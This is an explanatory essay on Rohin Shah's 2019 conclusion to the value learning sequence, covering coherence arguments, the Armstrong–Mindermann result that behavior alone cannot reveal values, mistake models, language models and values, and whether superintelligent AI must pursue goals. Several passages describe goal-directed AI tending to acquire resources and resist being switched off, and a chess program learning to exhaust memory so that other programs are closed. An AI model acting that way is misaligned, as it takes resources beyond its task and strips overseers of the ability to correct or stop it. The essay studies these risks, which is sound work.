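# Rohin Shah's conclusion to the value learning sequence

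## The post and the argument it answers

"Conclusion to the sequence on value learning" is an essay by the computer scientist Rohin Shah, posted on 3 February 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems do what people want. It closes a series of eighteen posts on value learning, in which a machine works out what people want from evidence about them, mainly their behavior, rather than from a goal written by a programmer. Shah concludes that learning a single correct statement of human values, good enough for a very powerful AI to maximize, looks extremely hard. He also concludes that the standard argument that nothing less will keep such an AI safe rests on a step that he thinks carries no information. If he is right, researchers can consider other designs, including systems that learn what people want in limited domains and continue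 to accept correction.

At the time, Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the introduction to a later talk by Shah, he began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He was best known for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field. He also worked on preference learning, so he was raising doubts about his own area of research. Eleven days after the essay appeared, CHAI announced two posts about his paper on inferring preferences from the state of the world in *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

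### How the sequence is built

The Alignment Forum opened in the autumn of 2018 and ran three series of posts in its first weeks. One was Shah's *Value Learning*, which came out over about three months and has three chapters.

The opening chapter, on ambitious value learning (the attempt to learn a complete utility function for an AI to maximize), is mostly other people's writing, which Shah collected and introduced with short notes. He wrote the definition at the start and the survey of future directions at the end. Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, argues informally that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior is not enough to determine what the person values, and Stuart Armstrong argues the same formally in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, then explains how a model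 can predict observed data well and still be wrong about the hidden quantity the researcher cares about. In a companion post, he and Owain Evans apply the point to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that an observed agent seems to be pursuing.

The next four posts, all by Shah, are about goals and utility functions. In them he examines why anyone thought a powerful AI needs a correct utility function. The last chapter has eight posts on narrow value learning, including the conclusion. Shah wrote all of them except *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which is by Christiano. The chapters follow the order of the reasoning. A proposed solution turns out to be very hard, so Shah returns to the argument that seemed to require it, finds that argument inadequate, and looks at what else one might build.

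### Four terms

The argument relies on a concept from decision theory called a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. The rule can also score whole histories instead of end results, which matters when earlier events count, as in keeping a promise.

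An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* for which the sum of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o* is largest. Suppose leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while taking it has a utility of 8 either way. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the maximizer takes it. If the chance is 10 percent, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so the maximizer leaves it.

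A policy describes what an agent does in every situation it could meet, but not why. A simple thermostat's policy is "Heat when the room is below 19 degrees, otherwise do nothing." A person's policy would be the same kind of description, but far longer, because it would have to cover every possible sequence of experiences.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimize hard for it. Suppose call length tracks good service tolerably well at a call center. If the center starts rewarding staff for short calls, calls will get shorter, partly because some staff will hang up on customers with difficult problems.

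### The argument for getting the utility function right

Shah's essay starts by restating the case he means to question, under the heading of the "obvious" approach. It has four premises:

1. People cannot exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because any weakness they could find, the agent could also find and repair.
2. Anything that cannot be exploited must be an expected utility maximizer, so a superintelligent AI must look like one to people.
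3. Because of Goodhart's law, maximizing a utility function that is even slightly wrong can lead to catastrophe.
4. Human values are complex and fragile, so the right utility function is difficult to get.

Exploiting an agent here means leading it through choices that it makes willingly but that leave it worse off by its own standards. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Shah cites for this part of the argument, gives an example with taxis. A traveler prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each move to a preferred city. After three rides the traveler is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. No utility function could produce these choices, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than itself. Strong optimization should remove such behavior, whether because the agent or its programmers notice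 the waste or because training rewards the version that stays put. Theorems going back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalize the example by showing that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as though it were maximizing expected utility.

Arbital states the claim more cautiously than Shah's summary does. It predicts that people will not be able to foresee any large, damaging inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. Harmless inconsistencies might survive because removing them is not worth the computing power. The argument also might not apply to some mind designs, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and is somehow prevented from modifying itself. Arbital even advises against safety plans that depend on advanced agents being coherent. Shah's wording, "must be an expected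 utility maximizer", omits these reservations, but his objection does not depend on them, and he says he agrees with every statement on the page.

The danger comes from the premise about slightly wrong utility functions. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the central post of the second chapter, Shah says the errors that matter are about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. A maximizer that got only this wrong could give everyone a lifetime of pleasant illusions and score it as a complete success. Human values contain many such concepts, so the worry is that leaving out any one of them could be ruinous.

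If all four premises hold, mathematics guarantees that any superintelligent AI will end up as an expected utility maximizer. Its builders can influence only which utility function it maximizes, and even a slightly wrong one may be fatal. Solving alignment then just means getting the utility function right.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Nobody expects to write such a function by hand, but machine learning is good at picking out a correct hypothesis from a vast number of candidates when it has enough data. Ambitious value learning, as Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines it, therefore has the AI learn an explicit utility function from human behavior and then maximize it. The approach is ambitious because a system that has learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they can, whereas one that imitates them can at best do as well as they do.

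Shah assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data that no one could collect, such as a person's reactions inside an arbitrarily complicated simulation after being given false memories of the life that led up to it. Under these assumptions, the AI never has to act on a half-learned utility function, the function is never applied to circumstances unlike those in the data, and the learning never gets stuck on a poor answer. This leaves what Shah calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior one would want, leaving aside how to compute it. He makes these generous assumptions to strengthen any negative result. If the approach runs into trouble even here, faster computers and larger datasets will not fix it.

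Readers questioned the definition when it appeared. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, pointed out that a person given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so a collection of simulated lives may not yield one consistent utility function. Shah replied that he did not plan to tackle this in the sequence, but that anyone who takes the point seriously has reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI maximizes a utility function, not only those that learn one. Dai also suggested first learning how people would like their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning the values only from lives of that kind. Shah thought this better than most proposals, but noted that it assumes people are not mistaken when they say how they want their lives to go. In another exchange, about whether a "true" human utility function exists to be learned,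 Shah said that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions and choose a function for which the best sequence is optimal. A commenter objected that "best" is as obscure as "true", and Shah conceded that he was speaking normatively.

Christiano's post contrasts ambitious value learning with narrow value learning. At the ambitious extreme, an AI learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, and it may choose quite different intermediate steps from the ones the person would have taken. At the narrow extreme, it learns the person's current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and doesn't need to know what the appointment is ultimately for.

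Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines the term differently, calling a method narrow when it produces the behavior people want in some limited domain and isn't expected to do so in novel circumstances. The simplest case is imitating a supervisor. Learning from a supervisor's judgments can go further, since she can often recognize good performance in a task she could not perform herself. Narrowness on this definition is a matter of degree. A program that learns which food someone likes is much narrower than one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them. When the domain is every possible situation, narrow value learning is almost the same as ambitious value learning. Shah remarks, with some annoyance, that his two definitions do not quite match, because he defined the ambitious kind by the utility function inferred and the narrow kind by the behavior observed.

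A commenter on that post noticed that Shah and Christiano define narrow value learning differently. Simply copying a person's actions counts for Shah, because it produces the right behavior, but not for Christiano, because the copier need not learn any goals. Shah replied that he had reused the term on purpose and that both definitions refer to the same thing, since a copier that works well in a domain would have to learn the relevant subgoals anyway. That is plausible for demanding tasks but less so for easy ones. The difference matters because a system can be narrow by Christiano's standard, concerned only with someone's present subgoals, while operating across a very wide range of situations.

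### The step that Shah rejects

Shah accepts that ambitious value learning is even harder than the fragility of human values suggests. He objects to the premise that any agent that cannot be exploited must maximize expected utility. He considers this premise empty rather than false, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, so describing an AI as an expected utility maximizer rules nothing out. The mathematics therefore does not determine what form the agent must take.

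That also limits what the premise about slightly wrong utility functions can show. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes a utility function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function would at worst cause a sore toe. Catastrophe follows from small errors in *goals*, meaning simple, high-level aims, and the argument from exploitability does not show that a superintelligent AI would have goals in this sense.

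Shah still grants that an AI whose internal reasoning consisted of maximizing a simple utility function would raise all the classic concerns. He also thinks people will likely build systems that try to pursue goals, and that these would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. But the danger would then come from how people chose to design the systems, not from a mathematical requirement that every superintelligence pursue a goal. Engineers could therefore try to build something equally useful without goal-seeking, whereas if mathematics required it, their only safeguard would be to choose the goal well.

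### Shah's caveat and the first readers

Near the top of the essay, Shah asks readers to treat its strong claims as "my impressions, not my beliefs." An impression here is how a question looks to someone from the arguments he has worked through himself, while a belief also takes into account that other well-informed people disagree. Shah guesses that many researchers will dispute his claims, or at least their strength, though he does not know what their arguments will be. He is still very confident about the coherence argument, writing that it provides no useful information "with almost the force of a theorem", and he attributes nearly all of his remaining uncertainty to the fact that other smart people find the argument important.

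The forum's response to the essay was warm but not unanimous. A moderator later gave it "curated" status, which brings selected posts to the attention of all the site's readers, and said he had wanted to do so for a long time. He did not necessarily agree with everything in the sequence, but he said it had changed his thinking about the whole topic and helped him understand a perspective that used to seem foreign. He hoped that curation would lead more people to read the rest. In May 2019 Shah answered questions about the sequence at an AI Safety Reading Group event, which CHAI publicized in *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019).

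Later writers on the forum have used the chapter on goals much more than the chapters on value learning itself. The post on coherence arguments has well over a hundred links from other posts and comments, several times as many as the post that defines narrow value learning, and it was still gaining links in May 2026.

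## Why behavior alone does not reveal values

Ambitious value learning has to infer what people want from what they do. But behavior depends both on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it. Someone who misses a deadline may not have cared about it, or may have cared a great deal and planned badly. An observer who sees only the behavior has to infer both at once, and observing more behavior does not resolve the ambiguity.

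### The theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. It describes a person by two functions. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and the total reward over time serves as a utility. A planner *p* takes a reward function and produces a policy, so all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias is in the planner. If π stands for the policy, then *p*(*R*) = π, and an observer can see only π. To make the AI's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the AI knows π perfectly. Watching the person for longer would then teach the AI nothing, and it would only have to split π into *p* and *R*.

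Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is short, because a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π meets the requirement. Every reward function therefore fits the behavior perfectly when paired with a suitable planner, so the behavior rules none of them out.

Suppose a woman at lunch can have cake or salad, and she takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit any behavior at all. Applied to her lunch, they look like this:

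| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What an AI maximizing this reward would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |

All three explanations predict her choice without error, but an AI that wants to help her should act differently depending on which one is true. Her friends might offer a fourth explanation, that she would rather eat healthily but gives in to temptation, which also predicts that she will choose cake.

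The greedy explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Over a lifetime this is absurd, because it counts every missed train and mistyped password as exactly what the person wanted, even though it sounds like common sense for a single choice such as lunch.

Researchers already knew that behavior does not fully determine the reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices. Other ambiguities disappear if one can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain no matter how many environments one observes, because the person may be irrational in all of them.

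It can also be expensive. Define the regret of a policy as the value that the best policy would have earned minus the value that this one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the AI might follow,

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

Whatever the AI does, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Suppose an AI choosing lunch doesn't know whether cake is worth −1 and salad 1, or the reverse. The worst mistake is to serve the dish worth −1, for a regret of 2. Tossing a coin brings the expected regret down to 1 in either case. The AI cannot guarantee less, because favoring one dish raises the expected regret if the other was right.

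### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation leads to the wrong explanations.

If a planner and reward fit the behavior, running the planner on the reward produces the policy π, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs in the table are barely longer than that program, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, plus a reward of zero.

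The believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. Experiments have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine, and the reason they differ. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people, and in the same person at different times, so they add information that the policy does not contain.

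A second and perhaps worse problem is that simplicity gives little help in telling a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the true pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel out. The behavior stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

This part of the paper is only semi-formal, for three reasons. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every rival is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but "reasonable" has no accepted definition. Second, "comparable" length is a loose standard. A gap of 20 bits is tiny compared with the length of a description of a human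 being, but if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as is usually assumed, the shorter explanation is still favored by about a million to one. Third, the claim that the believable explanation is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone who could define "believable" precisely would probably have solved the original problem.

Because of these gaps, some choice of language might happen to favor the right values. But someone would have to explain why it does, and that explanation would itself assume something about what people want.

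Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that values are unknowable. People often agree about each other's motives. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Looking inside the person is one way to bring in such assumptions. Suppose Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may think from Bob's confident manner that his hand is even better and want to flatter him by losing. The call fits both motives. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and she calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If her brain estimates that chance from Bob's manner and she calls when it is below one half,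 she wants him to win. But an observer would need a further assumption about which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### Modeling people's mistakes

Christiano describes the same difficulty in more practical terms. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He asks only for a reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and considers even this problem far from solved.

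To do better than the people it learns from, an AI has to know which parts of their behavior to disregard. That requires a mistake model, or error model, which is an assumption about how people's behavior departs from what would best serve their values. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. The usual machine learning approach doesn't supply one, because it selects whatever predicts behavior most accurately, and mistakes are part of the behavior. Asking what the human brain evolved to optimize doesn't help either, because the most likely answer is reproductive success. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

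Steinhardt and Evans show what happens when the mistake model is slightly wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the algorithm has to infer how much she values having finished. Delay makes the result slightly less valuable, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models of Alice that differed only in one assumption about procrastination. The first treated her as rational apart from random slips. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The second allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to immediate gains and losses, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

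A model that is wrong about a person's values may still predict their behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that correctly identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately, and training for predictive accuracy would then select the wrong account of the person's values.

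### What good assumptions can do

The theorem rules out inferring values without assumptions, but it leaves open how well one can do with good assumptions. Wei Dai's two-stage proposal assumes that people are right about how they want their lives to go, which Shah called its mistake model. Dai found the label a stretch, because he was almost certainly also mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wrote that he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he did not know how to let an AI influence his values safely. Shah agreed that the mistake model was incorrect and would not lead to the true utility function, but thought it might lead to one close enough for a great future.

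That reply is more hopeful than the argument Shah set out to examine, in which even slight errors can be fatal. The two are compatible only if the remaining errors are harmless, and nothing in the proposal guarantees that. Armstrong later tried to supply the missing assumptions, starting from simple comparisons that people make, each tied to the mental picture they had when they made it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a plan in which the AI would sort these "partial preferences" by how abstract they are and combine them from the top down into a utility function.

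In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues had also tested whether an AI could learn the mistake model from data. They simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all. The AI saw 8,000 examples of behavior and had to infer the rewards.

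A neural network served as the planner. In one method, the researchers gave the AI the rewards for 7,000 of the examples, and it learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In another, they gave it no rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the behavior. This method assumes that the agent is close to rational. Both methods also assume that an agent plans the same way in all the grids. To score each method, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it collected.

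| How the AI modeled the agent | Average share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that it makes random errors, with better actions more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

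The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The AI found almost worthless rewards when it had no assumption to connect behavior to rewards. Given such an assumption, learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong biases.

The same experiments also support the warning about prediction. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, left the rewards in place, and checked how often each method predicted the perfect planner's next move. The method in the last row predicted best, at 72.4 percent, even though it had learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards. When the researchers replaced the neural network with an almost exact planning algorithm, it predicted only 25.7 percent of the moves but recovered rewards worth 98.1 percent of the maximum. The low figure is not as bad as it looks, because several moves on a grid are often equally good.

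Approximate planning also performed worse than the exact algorithm. When the agent was a perfect planner, the methods using the neural network collected only about 87 percent of the possible reward, a loss roughly as large as the gain from learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in what psychologists already know about them. Since the agents were simulations with one bias each, the results are limited evidence of how the methods would handle real people.

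In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He had started the project because he accepted the argument for getting the utility function right. By the time of the interview he no longer accepted it, and he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from human behavior and then optimizing it perfectly would not work.

Biases can sometimes make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer learns more from the optimistic agent than from the rational one if they know about the optimism, but otherwise may misread its attitude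 to risk.

### How wrong a mistake model can be

Any model of the mistakes real people make will be partly wrong, so it matters which errors are tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a prize-winning 2023 paper that Joar Skalse summarized for the Alignment Forum in February 2025, gives exact conditions for when an error is tolerable. An inference passes one of its tests if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one.

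By that test, the assumption that people act perfectly fails if they make any mistake. It is much safer to assume that they make random mistakes but are more likely to take better actions. The inference still succeeds if the real pattern of mistakes is different, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Alice, who procrastinates, doesn't meet that condition because she does the wrong thing on most days.

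Other errors are harder to avoid. Almost any plausible mistake model, including one learned from data, can lead to wrong values if it misstates how much people discount the future or what they expect to follow from their actions. Restricting the possible reward functions in advance hardly helps. Discount rates and expectations are both difficult to measure, and both vary from person to person. Skalse thinks the main weakness of the analysis is that it treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so trivial and disastrous errors both count as failures. The results therefore show that exact inference is fragile, but not that the inferred values would be dangerous.

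### What language models know about values

Modern language models seem to have learned a lot about human values from text, without anyone writing down a mistake model. In 2023, Matthew Barnett based an argument on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He addressed it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long warned that human values are hard to specify. Yudkowsky's example was a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a literal-minded genie might grant by throwing her out of it.

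Barnett distinguishes three achievements: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about maximizing that function. He agrees that MIRI never doubted the first and that the third remains unsolved. His claim is about the second. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that a successor would soon serve as an adequate "human value function", and he thought MIRI should conclude that alignment was easier than it had believed. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he goes further and argues that GPT-4's good conduct is more likely a sign that alignment generalizes well than that the model understands morality without caring about it.

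Soares replied that the hard part had always been finding concepts that remain good targets when something very powerful optimizes for them, not knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labor. People's approval of particular outcomes does not identify such concepts, because an AI searching for whatever earns approval may find outcomes that only look good. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at finding such concepts too. Soares did not dispute that, but said that ordinary people cannot find them either, at least not directly or in a form that one could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He allowed that careful people could do it indirectly, for example by specifying a process for working out what is worth wanting.

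Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. The term can refer to the answers people give when asked, which a language model can report, or to the conclusions people would reach after long, careful reflection, which nobody has yet seen. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

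Language models do not refute the theorem, because text is behavior too. The sentence "I wish I had quit smoking years ago" fits any reward function if one allows a suitable planner. But text adds a vast record of people explaining and criticizing what they and others do, and this record contains their shared assumptions about mistakes. A model trained on it can reproduce those assumptions, which makes Barnett's claim plausible for everyday judgments, and more so now that models have improved greatly since GPT-4. However, the model also learns people's mistakes about themselves, as in Dai's proposal. Such errors may do little harm when someone asks for advice about an ordinary decision. They are far more dangerous when an AI searches through every possible future for the one with the highest score, because they can give a bad future a high score.

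## Whether a superintelligent system must pursue goals

The argument that a superintelligent AI would search for the highest-scoring future depends on a step that Shah rejects. He objects that a simple construction shows any behavior maximizes some utility function.

### A utility function for every policy

Take any policy. Let *h* be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let *a* be its next action. Shah defines

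U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it scores less. The policy therefore maximizes U, whatever the policy is.

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors, and it twitches left, left and then right. If the utility function U gives one point for starting with a left twitch, another for a second left, and a third for going right after two lefts, the robot earns every available point. If it breaks down at noon, it has maximized a function that gives a point for breaking down at noon. It won't gather spare parts to keep twitching, because it isn't trying to twitch. Shah agrees that a superintelligent machine trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat.

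A co-author of an earlier paper that used this construction pointed out that it needs a small repair. If the policy walks the robot off a ledge at step 10 and destroys it, the robot earns 10 points. A robot that disobeyed once at the ledge and then followed the policy for 90 more steps would earn 99, so the policy would no longer be the best one. Giving 0 points for every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.

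The same commenter doubted that the construction is very relevant to machines anyone could build. Most policies are so irregular that a computer could follow them only by looking up each action in a table larger than the universe, and the simpler policies may tend to look goal-directed. Shah replied that the twitching robot is simple too, though he accepted a version of the point as an argument about efficiency.

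Shah describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly, which gives it content even if every policy maximizes something. A full description of an agent's choices among 100 outcomes would have to list its pick from each of 4,950 pairs. If the choices never form a cycle, a ranking of the 100 outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many gambles over those outcomes, but 100 numbers still describe the agent's choices among them if those choices satisfy the theorem's conditions. Those numbers can be anything, so the theorem can't be used to predict which outcomes an AI would favor, and the danger depends on which ones it favors.

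He also suggests imagining a universe without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. The case for worrying about AI should be just as strong there. But the theorem would then require little more of an agent than picking A over C if it picks A over B and B over C. It would be strange if human extinction followed from that.

Coherence alone therefore does not show that an AI has goals, but Shah does not conclude from this that AI is safe. A year after the post, he wrote that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, and that he was not calling them wrong.

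A system without goals can still cause harm. One commenter remarked that chess programs had become superhuman without shutting down other programs to free up computing power. Another described how a chess program could learn to do so without any model of other programs. If it explored many moves early in a game, it could exhaust the computer's memory, and the operating system might then close other programs. The chess program would then have more memory and play better, so training would reinforce exploring many moves early.

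Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, accepted Shah's reasoning but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's interpretation, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent has goals, then uses the theorems to show that expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah answered this kind of objection by saying that, whatever Yudkowsky intended, people came away from his talks and essays believing that the theorems prove AI will have goals. Shah said the post would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier.

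### When it helps to speak of goals

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the post that opens the chapter on goals, Shah suggests as a rough test that an agent has a goal if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He counts human well-being as a goal, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admits that he has no theory for telling the two apart.

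A pocket calculator fails the test because describing it as an agent that wants to display correct answers leads to a false prediction. The description correctly predicts what the calculator shows for any sum. But it also predicts that the calculator will try to save itself when someone approaches with a hammer, since a smashed calculator displays nothing. The calculator could flash a warning, but it just keeps showing the last answer. Shah's construction supplies a utility function that fits everything the calculator does, including this, but nobody can write that function down without already knowing what the calculator does.

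In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer. A robot that only twitches is not goal-directed by this definition. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly, while a program that simulates the world and picks the action that scores highest under the robot's utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program is goal-directed, because asking what a player who wants to win would do is far easier than working through the code by hand. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than people to resemble the chess program, but leaves the argument for that to another post.

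Shah objected that the definition covers too much to support an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted something, but the laptops pose no risk of taking over the world. A defender of the definition answered that it is supposed to cover harmless things such as mice, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimizer. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the definition hard to use in advance. Another commenter noted that applying it to a proposed AI requires working out how the AI would behave, which is already enough to tell whether it would be dangerous.

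### Snapshots and histories

Shah's construction works only because U depends on the whole history. A utility function that depended only on the state of the world at one moment would rule out much more behavior. The traveler who pays for three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley is in the same place with $150 less. That is a loss if utility depends only on the current state, but not necessarily if it depends on the history, because the traveler may enjoy round trips.

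Several readers objected that Yudkowsky obviously had snapshots in mind. Shah agrees that the theorem is more informative when outcomes are snapshots, but the theorem applies equally to any set of outcomes. Restricting them to snapshots therefore adds a premise about what AIs care about.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo found the premise implausible even for people. An author might want someone to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot could settle whether she succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end and would not be satisfied by playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

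Ngo also argued that snapshots don't make inconsistency observable. The traveler returns to Berkeley slightly older and with memories of the trip, so nobody ever faces exactly the same choice twice. An observer has to decide which differences to ignore, and that already involves a judgment about what the traveler cares about. Any behavior is also consistent with being indifferent to everything.

One commenter tried to defend Yudkowsky's claim by grouping histories whenever no person, animal or other optimizer would care about the difference. No one cares about the exact order of a robot's twitches, so a utility function over these groups could not rank the order that occurred above any other. Ngo replied that this argument depends on facts about which goals are likely, and that the coherence theorems then add little to it.

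A later comment argued that the coherence arguments need a weaker premise. They work whether an agent cares about the state of the world at a single moment, at several future moments, or over a long stretch of time. They start to fail only when its preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about what those actions lead to. On this view, the premise to defend is that a superintelligent AI will care mostly about consequences.

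Formal work on power-seeking also depends on assumptions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that extra resources allow an agent to achieve strictly higher utility, and prove that the best strategy then uses them. Alex Turner draws reward functions at random and shows that, for most of them, a sufficiently patient agent steers toward situations from which it can reach more final states. The twitching robot is an exception to both results, because resources don't raise its score and its reward function is highly unusual. Turner acknowledged that people don't choose real AIs' rewards at random, but thought this mattered little because the result still shows what optimization tends to favor.

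### Thornley's attack on the theorems

Shah assumed that coherence theorems exist and questioned what they imply. These theorems are supposed to show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy would serve it better. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes this, including those that people in AI safety often cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, did not prove that an agent violating their conditions will lose anything.

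The condition most open to doubt is completeness, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. A woman might have three job offers: one in Paris at $60,000, the same job at $59,000, and a quite different one in Rome. She prefers the higher Paris salary to the lower one but can't rank Rome against either. She might give up the better Paris offer for Rome, then Rome for the worse Paris offer, and end up with a salary $1,000 lower. She can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down, so once she has given up the better Paris offer for Rome, she will refuse the worse one.

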